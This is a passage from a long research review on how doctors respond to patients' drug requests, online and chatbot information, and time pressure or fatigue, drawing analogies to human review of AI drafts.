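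Doctors recorded a diagnosis of depression, or possible depression, for 50% of the patients with adjustment disorder who made a request and 18% of those who did not. The request may have persuaded some doctors that the patient was depressed, while others may have chosen a diagnosis to justify the prescription. The medical records do not show which happened. An auditor who compared the prescriptions with the charts would often find that they matched, because the request had influenced both.

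Some doctors probably prescribed against their own judgment. In his Senate testimony, Kravitz cited an earlier study of 1,431 visits in Sacramento and Vancouver that asked doctors whether they would prescribe the same drug to a similar patient. Doctors were much more likely to answer "possibly" or "unlikely" when they had prescribed an advertised drug that the patient requested.

A doctor can also reasonably give weight to a request, because a patient who asks about antidepressants may be more distressed than she appears in a short first visit. In the trial, the request was not evidence of a more serious illness, since the actors had the same symptoms whether or not they asked, but the doctors could not have known this.

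### How far the trial's results extend

Doctors suspected they had seen an actor in only 13% of visits, and adjusting for their suspicion did not change the results. Between 53% and 61% of the doctors invited at each site took part. These doctors knew that actors would come at some point and that the study concerned social influences on their practice, which may have made them more careful than usual.

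Because the actors followed scripts, the trial measured the effect of a request but not how often advertising leads real patients to make one, or which patients do. If advertisements mainly prompt people with mild symptoms, the unnecessary prescriptions could outweigh the improved care. The trial also covered only first visits by new patients. A doctor who did not treat depression immediately might have done so a few weeks later.

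Kravitz and colleagues saw their results as a challenge to the "learned intermediary" rule, a US legal doctrine that treats the doctor as an informed safeguard between the drug company and the patient. The industry had defended its advertisements similarly, arguing that patients and companies cannot prescribe and that the doctor decides whether a drug is warranted. Regulators make the same assumption when they rely on a person to check AI outputs, but the size of the effect in this trial cannot be used to estimate the effect of an AI's draft.

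### Requests for painkillers

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) tested whether the effect extends to other drugs. They showed each of 192 primary care physicians from six US states videos of two patients and asked how they would treat each patient. One patient had undiagnosed back pain that strongly suggested sciatica, pain from an irritated nerve running down the leg. The other had already been diagnosed with osteoarthritis of the knee. In half of the sciatica videos, the patient asked for oxycodone, an addictive opioid. In half of the knee videos, the patient asked for Celebrex, an anti-inflammatory drug. In the remaining videos, the patient asked only for something to help with the pain.

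When a patient asked for oxycodone, 19.8% of the doctors said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% when the patient made only a general request. For Celebrex, the rates were 53% and 24%. Asking by name had a much larger relative effect for oxycodone, but about four in five doctors still would not have prescribed it.

The oxycodone request mostly changed which opioid the patient would get. Doctors who heard it were more likely to choose a strong narcotic and less likely to choose a weak one. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis, reports that 66% of doctors would prescribe any narcotic with the request and 55% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

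These doctors had no patient in the room, so saying no would not have disappointed anyone, prolonged a visit or provoked a complaint. This means r in the reviewer's choice was close to zero. The request still had an effect, so social pressure is unlikely to be the only reason that doctors follow requests. A named drug may come to mind more easily. The sciatica patient also said that a spouse's leftover oxycodone pill had worked well the night before, which some doctors may have treated as useful clinical information.

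The experiment was less suited than the antidepressant trial to measuring gatekeeping, because it did not include a similar patient for whom the requested drug was clearly right or clearly wrong. It can show that a request influenced a doctor's decision, but not how often doctors catch inappropriate requests.

McKinlay and colleagues also varied the patient's race, sex and social class, and recruited equal numbers of male and female doctors and of more and less experienced doctors. None of these traits, nor any feature of the practice, predicted whether a doctor would agree to a request. In an earlier conference abstract, *Do patient medication requests affect primary care physician prescribing?*, McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2013) concluded that who the patient and doctor are has no effect on whether a request succeeds. That conclusion is too strong for the oxycodone experiment.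 Only 20 doctors in total would have prescribed the drug, so the researchers could have detected only large differences between groups.

Individual doctors may still differ a good deal. In the antidepressant trial, some were consistently more willing to prescribe than others, even after the researchers accounted for the patient's condition and request. Sex and specialty did not predict which doctors these were. An organization that wanted reviewers who resist pressure would probably have to test them, because credentials would not identify them.

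### When a request arouses suspicion

A request can also make a doctor suspicious. Fischer and colleagues examined how often the doctors in the sciatica experiment suspected drug-seeking, which means trying to obtain a drug without a medical need for it. Of the 96 doctors who heard the request for oxycodone, 20 (21%) listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3 (3%) of the 96 who heard a general request. In interviews, 52 of 95 doctors who had heard the oxycodone request brought up drug-seeking.

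Doctors who suspected drug-seeking were more likely to say they would ask about a history of substance abuse, but most still left out this most obvious question. Seven of the 23 doctors who listed drug-seeking said they would ask it (30%), compared with 18 of the other 169 (11%).

Of the 52 doctors who raised drug-seeking in the interviews, only 2 concluded it was the most likely explanation, and neither prescribed a narcotic. The most common reason for dismissing it was that the patient seemed truthful and the story fit. Doctors mentioned the patient's tone of voice, visible pain and missed work, and one was reassured that the man said he was a vice president. Professional actors had supplied all of these cues. A doctor who relies on them is judging how convincing the request is, which is easy but gives only weak evidence of whether the patient needs the drug.

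Doctors who suspected drug-seeking seem to have been more likely to refuse a request for oxycodone. Among the doctors who heard the request, the published figures imply that at most 2 of the 20 who listed drug-seeking would have prescribed oxycodone (10%), compared with at least 17 of the other 76 (22%). Fischer and colleagues found a smaller difference across all the doctors, with 9% of those who listed drug-seeking willing to prescribe oxycodone, compared with 11% of the others. That comparison is misleading because nearly all of the suspicious doctors had heard the request, while more than half of the others had not and so had little reason to prescribe the drug.

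Suspicion may therefore have halved oxycodone prescribing, though the numbers are so small that the difference could be chance. There is less evidence that it reduced opioid prescribing in general, since 61% of the suspicious doctors and 60% of the others would have prescribed some narcotic.

The films do not show whether the suspicion was justified. The researchers did not write the patient as a drug-seeker, but they included one warning sign, the use of a spouse's medication. More suspicion would help only if it fell mainly on patients who did not need the drug.

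### How doctors said no

The recordings from the antidepressant trial also show how doctors refuse requests. I.M. Matters' *Successful strategies found for refusing antidepressant requests* (2010) describes 199 visits in which actors requested an antidepressant and asked again if the first request did not produce a prescription. Doctors prescribed no antidepressant in 88 of these visits, and the researchers analyzed 84 of those.

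Doctors rejected the request outright in only 5 visits (6%). In 53 visits (63%), they considered the patient's perspective by exploring why she had asked, referring her to a mental health professional or suggesting another diagnosis. In the remaining 26 (31%), they took a more biomedical approach, for example by prescribing a sleep aid or ordering tests. Some of these refusals were partial concessions, because the patient left with a different drug.

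The actors rated their satisfaction after each visit, and the researchers counted a score of 9 or 10 as excellent. The actors gave excellent ratings to 43% of the refusals in which the doctor took up the patient's perspective, compared with 10% of the other refusals. The 43% covers all three ways of taking up the patient's perspective, so it does not show how well exploring the patient's reasons works by itself. The comparison is also weak evidence about outright rejection, because 26 of the 31 other refusals involved a sleep aid or tests.

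The researchers also did not assign doctors to a way of refusing. Doctors who ask about a patient's reasons may be warmer or more attentive in other ways, and the actors may have been rating those qualities. The actors did not know the study's hypotheses, but they were not real patients who had hoped for relief and left without it. The results make it plausible that doctors who handle the conversation well can reduce the drop in ratings that follows a refusal, but they do not establish that training would achieve this.

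A tactful refusal can also be a mistake. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors turned down 53% of requests from patients with adjustment disorder, but also 36% of those from patients with depression. The satisfaction scores do not distinguish between these two groups of refusals. A doctor who learned only to refuse pleasantly might refuse more often without getting better at deciding whom to refuse.

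Some ways of refusing give the doctor another chance to get the decision right. *Media, messages, and medication*, a review of how doctors can reconcile what patients want with what they need, describes a "contingency strategy" in which the doctor starts with the preferred treatment, or with watchful waiting, and agrees to switch if the patient has not improved after a set time. The doctor can also promise a phone call in a few days, which reassures the patient and may reveal that the first decision was wrong.

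Several doctors in the oxycodone interviews similarly proposed prescribing a few days' supply, then examining the patient or ordering a scan before deciding whether to continue. A patient who does not need the drug would then receive less of it, and the doctor would have time to gather evidence that was not available during the first visit. This works only if the doctor does the second check, and the researchers could not observe whether these doctors would have done so.

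## Surveys of doctors whose patients bring online or chatbot findings

In the experiments with actors, the researchers decided what the patient asked for. Surveys of practicing doctors cover requests real patients make, including those based on something they read online, but the surveys depend on what doctors remember and are willing to admit.

### Patients with web pages

Between November 2000 and February 2001, researchers mailed a questionnaire to 2,000 randomly selected US physicians, and 1,050 (53%) completed it. Of those who responded, 85% had seen a patient who brought information from the internet to a visit.

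A random half of the doctors were asked about their last visit with a patient who brought in findings, and 430 of them had one to describe. Asking about a single recent visit makes doctors less likely to focus on their most memorable patients. Nine in ten of the patients wanted the doctor's opinion of what they had found. Some also wanted a change of medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral (13%). The doctors considered 74% of the information at least somewhat accurate.

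The researchers asked whether the request was inappropriate for the patient's health, and whether the doctor did what the patient wanted:

| Doctor's view of the request | Visits | Complied fully | Complied partly | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 128 | 4% | 59% | 37% |
| Not inappropriate | 273 | 32% | 59% | 9% |

The researchers concluded that physicians "appear to acquiesce to clinically-inappropriate requests", either to protect the relationship with the patient or because refusing takes time. This conclusion rests almost entirely on the 59% who complied partly, since only about 5 of the 128 doctors gave the patient everything she asked for. The published results do not show what partial compliance involved. The same survey answer might cover a sound compromise, such as responding to a demand for a scan with a physical examination and a promise to reconsider in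 two weeks, and unnecessary care, such as ordering a scan the patient didn't need but refusing a referral to a surgeon.

Doctors were also just as likely to comply partly when they had no objection to the request, so partial compliance may have been their usual response to patients with printouts. Only 9% of patients who wanted a test, a referral or a change of medication got exactly what they asked for.

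The scrutiny score can be adapted to these figures by treating the doctor's own opinion of the request as correct. If only outright refusal counts as rejection, the detection rate is 0.37 and the false-rejection rate is 0.09, for a score of 0.28. If partial compliance also counts, the rates are 0.96 and 0.68, and the score is the same. Adapted this way, the score measures how closely the doctors' decisions followed their opinions, and 0.28 indicates a real but weak link.

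When the researchers accounted for other factors, judging a request inappropriate was still the strongest predictor of refusal, multiplying its odds by 4.4. Believing the information was inaccurate multiplied the odds by 3. Doctors may have exaggerated both judgments afterward to justify a refusal, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with doctors simply going along with their patients.

The survey also gives little evidence that lack of time led doctors to give in. Doctors who lacked time to discuss the information were less likely to comply fully than those who had enough (13% versus 29%), and they refused about as often (19% versus 17%).

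### What a refusal costs

The same doctors reported how the visit had affected their relationship with the patient and their use of time:

| | Complied fully | Complied partly | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship worsened | 0% | 6% | 27% |
| Visit became less time-efficient | 27% | 36% | 59% |

Partial compliance avoided most of the damage to the doctor-patient relationship, which may help explain why doctors chose it so often. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a worse relationship were about four times as high when doctors refused.

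Feeling challenged was more strongly associated with a worse relationship. The 17% of doctors who thought the patient was challenging their authority had about 15 times the odds of reporting a worse relationship, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.5 to 40.5. It is also unclear which caused which, because a conversation that goes badly can leave a doctor feeling challenged. Overall, 38% of doctors thought the information had improved the relationship and 8% thought it had harmed it.

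Doctors who felt challenged or considered the request inappropriate were also more likely to report that the visit had become less efficient, even after adjustment. Refusing the request did not independently predict such reports. The disagreement may take up time whether or not the doctor grants the request.

A later study by Jerant, Fenton, Kravitz and colleagues examined family-medicine visits and patients' satisfaction. According to I.M. Matters (2017), patients made at least one request in 897 of 1,319 visits (68%), and clinicians granted 1,441 of 1,691 requests (85%). The researchers compared granted and denied requests of seven types, including referrals, antibiotics and laboratory tests. After they adjusted for patients' health, personality and worry about their health, denials were associated with lower satisfaction. Ross, a journal editor quoted in The Rheumatologist, says that explaining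 why a service is unnecessary takes longer than agreeing and processing the order.

The 85% is only an approval rate. Most of the requests may have been sensible, in which case granting them was good care.

### Requests that doctors consider unnecessary

Some surveys cover only care that the doctor did not think the patient needed. Kaul and colleagues (2015), in *Physician Response to Patient Request for Unnecessary Care*, analyzed a 2009 survey of 840 US primary care physicians, with response rates between 61% and 73% depending on specialty. In the past year, 51.9% had "sometimes" or "often" referred a patient to a specialist because the patient wanted it, even though they believed the referral was not indicated, and 10.6% had "never" done so. On request, 38.7% had sometimes or often prescribed a brand-name drug when an equivalent generic was available.

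As reviewers, these doctors had already checked the request and found the problem. They then had to weigh the trouble of refusing against what they would lose by giving in, and doctors rarely suffer for making an unnecessary referral. Better training in judging requests would not have changed these decisions. The brand-name prescriptions are a milder lapse, because the patient still received a suitable drug and the harm was mainly to whoever paid for it.

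Among doctors in practices of one or two physicians, 52% sometimes or often prescribed brand-name drugs on request, compared with 34% in larger practices. So did 47% of doctors with more than 30 years of experience, compared with 27% of those with less than 10. Kaul and colleagues suggest that established doctors in small practices may want to avoid conflict with patients they know. This could explain why experience made no difference in McKinlay's video experiment, in which the patients were strangers.

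But a doctor who answers "sometimes" could be giving way once in 50 requests or once in 3. A survey for Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary care, asked about a more specific situation. AJMC's *Doctors think others often prescribe unnecessary care* reports that 48% of doctors said that when a patient insists on an unnecessary test, they advise against it but order it anyway. Another 5% said they just order it. The advice may persuade some patients to drop the request, but those who still insist get the test from these doctors.

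Such requests may also be less common than doctors' general impressions suggest. In the same survey, 47% of doctors said that one patient a week asks for something unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare's *Don't blame patients for unnecessary care* describes a study at three Philadelphia-area hospitals in which researchers questioned cancer clinicians immediately after visits, when they had little time to misremember. Patients had asked for a medical intervention in only 440 of 5,050 visits (8.7%). Differences in setting and in what each study counted as a request probably explain part of the gap between this figure and the 68% in family medicine.

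### Patients with chatbots

Almalki and AlMubarak (2026), in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia in January and February 2026. Of these, 54% said they were familiar with AI health tools. Only 20% agreed that the tools' health information is reliable, while 33% disagreed and 47% were neutral. Younger doctors viewed the tools far more favorably than older ones.

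Two-thirds of the doctors (262) had met a patient in the previous six months who used AI to look for health information. Among these doctors:

- 79% said they spend more time on visits in which patients present such information.
- 76% discuss the information with the patient.
- 66% find that patients' use of AI makes clinical decisions harder.
- 55% take the information into account.

All 393 doctors were asked to choose from a list of risks that arise when patients use AI to diagnose themselves. Incorrect self-diagnosis was the most common choice (30%) and unnecessary medical intervention the least common (11%). It seems that few of these doctors worried that they would miss a chatbot's mistake and treat a patient because of it. The questionnaire had no questions about whether doctors granted requests based on AI advice, or how they checked that advice.

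Almalki and AlMubarak recruited doctors through social media and asked them to share the questionnaire, so the response rate is unknown and doctors with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. The 79% who said they spend more time with these patients cannot be compared directly with the 38% of US doctors who said in 2001 that a patient's internet findings had made their last such visit less efficient. The US doctors were describing one visit, while doctors in the Saudi survey were responding to a general statement.

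Written accounts and interviews show more about what happens in these visits, but not how often it happens. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, analyzed comments that 311 South Korean psychiatrists wrote in late 2025. Some described patients who checked their advice against a chatbot or requested drugs it had recommended. One described a patient who became angry because a psychiatrist's diagnosis differed from ChatGPT's. According to this account, the psychiatrist was right, and ChatGPT was wrong because the patient had told it only about the symptoms they acknowledged. Another respondent was impressed by a patient who made good use of a short appointment by bringing summaries of conversations with an AI and asking for the doctor's opinion.

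For *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 6 staff members who handle patients' complaints. A cardiologist said more and more patients bring recommendations from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. He compares the evidence with them, and sometimes spends longer explaining why the AI's advice does not suit them than discussing their treatment. Another doctor described having to see 50 patients in a morning. In a four-hour morning, that would leave less than five minutes each, so a long discussion of a chatbot's advice would take time from other patients.

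Patients report less friction than doctors do. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 people described how a doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information about their symptoms. Of these, 58% described the reaction as collaborative, 24% as neutral, 6% as dismissive and 3% as defensive. A doctor who reacted well may have checked the information carefully or may simply have given in to the patient.

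*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot and compared how doctors rated their consultations. Its estimates imply that a doctor whose patients all used the chatbot would be about 22 percentage points less likely to call a patient "very compliant" than a doctor whose patients did not use it. The paper found weaker evidence that chatbot users described their symptoms more clearly. The ratings do not show whether less compliant patients were resisting good advice or questioning bad advice.

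### What a tailored argument changes

A web page in 2001 addressed everyone with a given disease, so a doctor could often see that it did not fit the patient. The US doctors considered 18% of the material irrelevant, and they refused 33% of the time in those visits, compared with 15% when it was relevant. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) describes how patients can now upload their own test results and clinicians' notes to a chatbot. An answer based on a woman's own kidney tests will look relevant to her even if it recommends the wrong dose. The paper warns that fluent writing is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either.

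An error may also lie in what the patient told the chatbot. In the Korean case, the AI's diagnosis may have been reasonable for the symptoms it received, and a doctor who examined only the answer might have found nothing wrong. A doctor has to take a full history to discover the missing symptoms, and that is most of the work of making a diagnosis. One shortcut is to read the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of chatbot use by psychiatric patients, describes a proposal that clinicians encourage patients to bring both their prompts and the chatbot's replies.

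Doctors can take a chatbot's role into account only if they know the patient used one. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports that some patients passed on what they had learned without naming the source, because they feared rejection or did not want to seem disrespectful. One man who did show his doctor information from the chatbot recalled that the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said that ChatGPT should examine him. Kahlon and colleagues cite a US survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 63% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, although the survey did not ask specifically about doctors.

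A doctor who does not know that a patient has used a chatbot may mistake the chatbot's account of the symptoms for the patient's own. If the patient then requests a drug that fits those symptoms, the history and the request will seem to support each other, even though both came from the chatbot.

A chatbot could also make it harder for doctors to refuse a patient's request. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients used AI to prepare for visits and to negotiate decisions about their care. A patient who hears "no" can enter the doctor's reasons into the chatbot and return with a reply to each of them. Some doctors may plausibly give in sooner as a result, but none of these studies tested this.

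Better preparation can also improve patients' requests. If a chatbot finds a drug interaction that the doctor overlooked, the patient's request is a useful check on the doctor, and dismissing it would be a false rejection. The Saudi doctors' low opinion of AI health information does not show how often such dismissals would be mistakes, because the survey did not test the information's accuracy.

### Whether doctors judge the material correctly

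None of these surveys or interview studies measured how accurately doctors judge what patients bring. In the US internet survey, the same doctor decided whether the information was accurate, whether the request was appropriate and whether the patient's care had suffered. If a doctor mistook a good request for a bad one and refused it, the results would count it as a refusal of an inappropriate request. Kaul and colleagues' survey has the same limitation, and the researchers suspect that doctors also underreported how often they gave in, because admitting it is embarrassing.

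A field experiment registered as *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* avoids relying on memory. The plan is to send between 288 and 960 physicians an inquiry from a simulated patient. Some inquiries include a diagnosis from an AI, some include a recommendation from a friend of a friend, and the rest include neither. An AI system then plays the patient in the follow-up conversation.

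This design can show whether doctors treat a chatbot's suggestion differently from an acquaintance's. It can also measure how often doctors catch wrong suggestions and how often they reject correct ones, but only if the suggestion is correct for some patients and wrong for others, and the researchers establish which before any doctor replies.

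## Prescribing records: what time pressure and fatigue do

Researchers can seldom tell from prescribing records which prescriptions were wrong, but antibiotics for colds are a partial exception. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not work against viruses, so an antibiotic prescribed for a cold is usually a mistake. Electronic records also include times, so researchers can check whether doctors make this mistake more often when they are hurried or late in the day.

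### Shorter and longer visits

Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, analyzed 8.1 million visits to 8,091 US primary care doctors in 2017. They measured each visit from when the doctor opened the examination in the electronic record to when the doctor closed it. They compared each doctor's shorter visits with the same doctor's longer ones, because some doctors may both work quickly and prescribe freely, which could skew a comparison between fast and slow doctors. They also adjusted for the patient's age, insurance, chronic conditions and number of diagnoses.

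They examined antibiotics for upper respiratory infections, opioid painkillers prescribed with benzodiazepines (sedatives that make opioids more dangerous), and drugs that specialists advise older people to avoid.

| | Share of visits | Change per extra minute (percentage points) | Change per ten extra minutes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless antibiotic for a respiratory infection | 55.7% | −0.11 | −1.1 |
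| Opioid with a benzodiazepine for a painful condition | 3.4% | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Risky drug for a patient aged 65 or older | 1.1% | +0.004 | +0.04 |

Ten minutes is a large difference in primary care, where the typical doctor in the study averaged about 19 minutes per patient. Yet if ten more minutes had the effect the estimate implies, the share of patients given an antibiotic they did not need would fall only from 55.7% to 54.6%, or by about one patient in 90.

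Risky prescribing for older patients rose with visit length. Neprash and colleagues consider the increase too small to matter clinically, and in absolute terms it is. Relative to how often doctors prescribed these drugs, however, the increase is about 4% for ten extra minutes, compared with falls of 2% for antibiotics and 3% for the opioid combination. The researchers suggest that extra time in a visit for a cold goes to the cold, while a longer visit with an older patient may cover several other problems. Many of the risky prescriptions may also have been refills, which take less time than discussing whether to stop the drug.

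Neprash and colleagues caution against reading the results as cause and effect. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an antibiotic may spend three minutes explaining why, so the visit counts as a longer one without an antibiotic even if the doctor was never short of time. In longer visits, doctors may also record a different diagnosis that justifies the antibiotic, which would make the prescribing in those visits look better than it was.

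### A national analysis that found no link

In *Association between antibiotic prescribing and visit duration*, Shapiro, King and colleagues used national surveys from 2014 to 2016 to study 9,698 visits for respiratory infections to US doctors' offices and emergency departments. Office visits averaged 19.8 minutes when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic and 20.1 minutes without one. After adjustment, visits with an antibiotic were 0.2 minutes shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 minutes shorter to 0.9 minutes longer. The researchers found no significant difference in emergency departments either, and concluded that factors other than time may be more responsible for the overuse of antibiotics.

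The two studies differ in design and size. Shapiro and colleagues compared visits across doctors, so differences in style between doctors could hide a pattern within each doctor's day. They also included ear infections, sinusitis and some pneumonia, for which an antibiotic may be right. They did this partly to prevent doctors who relabel a cold as sinusitis from distorting the result, but it means the analysis covers antibiotic prescribing in general, not only needless prescriptions. Their study also included only a small fraction of the number of visits in the other study.

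The results are still closer than they look. Neprash and colleagues estimated how the chance of a prescription changes with each additional minute of a visit, while Shapiro and colleagues estimated the difference in length between visits with and without a prescription. If a doctor's visits for colds vary in length with a standard deviation of about 10 minutes (an assumption, since neither paper gives the figure), the Neprash estimate implies that visits with an antibiotic are about half a minute shorter, which is well inside Shapiro's confidence interval. Shapiro's smaller study could not have detected a difference of this size, so the effect Neprash found is not big enough to contradict Shapiro's conclusion.

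A doctor's overall workload may matter more than the length of one visit. The literature review *What out-of-hours antibiotic prescribing practices are contributing to antibiotic resistance* describes a study of 440 general practitioners in Norway. The busiest fifth prescribed antibiotics for 36.6% of respiratory infections, compared with 28.1% for the least busy fifth. But these are different doctors, and prescribing freely may be the reason some of them see more patients.

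### Antibiotics over a clinic session

In 2014, the Boston physician Jeffrey Linder and colleagues published a study of 21,867 visits for respiratory infections to 204 clinicians, who worked in morning and afternoon sessions of about four hours. *Doctors and Decision Fatigue* (2014) reports relative increases in antibiotic prescribing of 1% in the second hour of a session, 14% in the third and 26% in the fourth, compared with the first. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day*, Linder put the absolute difference at about 5% more patients by the end of a session.

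Modest (2015), in *Primary Care Corner with Geoffrey Modest MD*, gives approximate rates for the conditions that never call for antibiotics, which made up 65% of the visits:

| Time | Share given an antibiotic |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 26% |
| 11 a.m. | 33% |
| 1 p.m. | 31% |
| 4 p.m. | 34% |

The small drop after lunch fits the idea that doctors tire and partly recover. But Modest, a physician, points out that even fresh clinicians gave needless antibiotics to about a quarter of these patients. If the 8 a.m. rate is a rested doctor's rate, tiredness and hurry together explain at most 8 of every 34 needless prescriptions at 4 p.m.

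Linder attributed the pattern to "decision fatigue", the idea that people drift toward easier choices after making many decisions. He had expected prescribing to spike just before closing time if doctors were just trying to finish, but it climbed steadily. This is weak evidence against time pressure, because time pressure also builds steadily when a doctor runs a little over with each patient.

### When the easier choice is not to prescribe

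Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, tested the idea on drugs for which fatigue should have opposite effects. They argued that prescribing is usually the easier choice when a patient has symptoms and wants relief, but that doing nothing is easier with a statin, which lowers cholesterol to prevent heart disease. To prescribe one, the doctor has to think of the drug, look up old test results and persuade a patient who may feel well.

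Their main sample covered 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian general practitioners between 2013 and 2016. They estimated how the odds of a prescription changed after 15 more patients, about an average day's work:

| Drug | What the researchers expected | Change in odds after 15 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Rise | +8.7% |
| Opioids | Rise | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines | Rise | −6.3% |
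| Statins | Fall | −21.9% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Fall | −25.0% |

The results held in a second sample from 2000 to 2003, except that benzodiazepine prescribing no longer changed. Maier and colleagues suggest that strict Australian rules may have made opioids an exceptional choice rather than the easy option. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the prediction had failed.

The adjusted estimate implies that doctors' antibiotic prescribing rate would rise from 10% for their first patient of the day to only about 12% for their 40th. The raw rate for the 40th patient is higher, at 16.6%, but only doctors with very full schedules see that many patients, and those doctors may prescribe more antibiotics throughout the day.

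Even the adjusted figures may reflect differences between the patients seen at different times of day. The researchers could not tell booked appointments from walk-ins. If people with sudden infections fill the late slots and people with chronic conditions book the early ones, antibiotic prescriptions will rise and statin prescriptions will fall through the day even if no doctor gets tired. This is less of a problem for Linder's study because all of its patients had respiratory infections, though the sicker or more insistent ones might still have come later in the day.

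If Maier and colleagues are right about the cause, fatigue makes a gatekeeper choose whatever takes less effort, whether or not that is approval. A tired reviewer of AI drafts would approve more of them if approval took one click and rejection required a written reason, but would let more good drafts lapse if each approval required a phone call.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

The strongest evidence against decision fatigue comes from a telephone advice line in Sweden. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, who rated how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, the cautious choice, and would more often give their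 own usual rating for that type of complaint.

The hardest problem in such research is separating the effects of fatigue from those of time of day. In this study, the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped in the afternoon, when nurses from both took calls from the same queue in practically random order. The morning nurses had by then worked an average of 6.5 hours and the afternoon nurses 0.6 hours, but the two groups gave similar ratings. Nurses' ratings were also similar before and after a break.

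Andersson and colleagues also reported that, across the whole day, the share of calls with the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% at about 8 a.m. to 19.3% at about 6 p.m. The rise probably reflects which people call in the evening, when other services have closed. The researchers could easily have attributed it to fatigue and reached the opposite conclusion.

They report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This ratio overstates the case against a small effect, because the researchers treated enormous effects as possible beforehand, which makes any small difference look like none. Their estimates are more informative. Nurses near the end of a shift had 7% higher odds of choosing their usual rating, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. That range excludes an increase as large as the one in Linder's fourth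 hour, but it includes Maier and colleagues' estimate for antibiotics, which would be about 13% when scaled to the roughly 21 extra calls that the morning nurses had handled. The comparison is loose because the outcomes are different, but the Swedish study does not rule out effects as small as the one in the Australian study.

The nurses' work was also scheduled differently from the doctors', which could reconcile the findings. A doctor who spends too long with one patient keeps the next booked patient waiting, but nurses who draw calls from a shared queue have no list of their own to fall behind on. If the climb in Linder's study came from running late and not from tiredness, a shared queue would largely remove it.

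More recent data add to the doubts. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, examined 2 million visits to Israeli military doctors. Antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory infections showed no consistent trend, at 9.7% of visits in the 8 a.m. hour and 8.8% in the 4 p.m. hour. Between those hours, sick leave fell from 12.4% of visits to 8.0%, and referrals to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%.

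The researchers interpret the changes in sick leave and referrals as signs of fatigue. Yet many soldiers presumably want sick leave, so tired doctors who gave in to patients should have granted more of it. The researchers answer that tired military doctors favor what suits the organization. A simpler possible explanation is that soldiers too ill to work come in the morning. If both a rise and a fall can count as signs of fatigue, it is hard to disprove the fatigue explanation with records like these. Andersson and colleagues' predictions therefore deserve extra weight, because they were made in advance.

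In the wider literature, 45% of quantitative tests showed a significant effect of decision fatigue, according to *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025), which found 82 publications. Chance alone would produce far fewer significant results, but confounding by time of day could produce many. The percentage also does not show how large the effects are. The review found that researchers defined and measured decision fatigue inconsistently.

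In interviews for *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*, doctors and nurse practitioners described prescribing antibiotics and benzodiazepines more often as a shift went on. The Australian records show the same increase for antibiotics but not for benzodiazepines, though they come from daytime practice, which may differ from out-of-hours work.

### Why refusing takes longer than approving

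Whatever role fatigue plays, most of these researchers note that refusing a prescription takes longer than writing one. Linder told The Pharmaceutical Journal that most doctors know they should not prescribe antibiotics for certain respiratory conditions, but that giving patients what they want is the easiest way to finish.

Time pressure therefore makes both checking and refusing harder for a gatekeeper. A doctor who is behind schedule has less time to look up a kidney test or explain a refusal. The loss from a wrong approval does not grow to match, so both changes favor approval. With colds, doctors often know without further checks that an antibiotic is useless, so the antibiotic studies mostly measure the difficulty of refusing.

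Other decisions fit this account. In a study of primary care practices described in CMAJ, orders for mammograms fell by about 16% from the start to the end of the day. Ordering a screening test usually involves a discussion with the patient. In another study, doctors performing colonoscopies, who have nobody to persuade during the procedure, were no more likely to miss growths later in the day or when they were running late. Mammogram orders may instead fall because patients seen late in the day want to leave sooner and decline the discussion themselves.

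Researchers in Philadelphia tried to reduce doctors' work by having an electronic reminder prompt medical assistants to prepare flu shot orders, so that the doctor only had to approve them. More patients got the shot, but the vaccination rate still dropped by the end of the day. A prepared order saves the doctor some clicks, but someone still has to talk to the patient about the shot.

A reviewer who is behind schedule will feel the effort of rewriting an AI draft in the same way, though the size of the effect could be quite different. An organization that reviews AI outputs can measure this effect more cleanly than a clinic can, by randomly assigning outputs to reviewers at different points in their shifts and comparing how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

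### When extra minutes would not help

In Neprash and colleagues' data, visits scheduled for 30 minutes lasted only 4 minutes longer than those scheduled for 10, so scheduling longer appointments may give doctors little extra time. At 0.11 percentage points per minute, those 4 minutes would correspond to a fall of less than half a percentage point in needless antibiotics. The researchers recommend combining longer visits with other measures, such as decision-support software.

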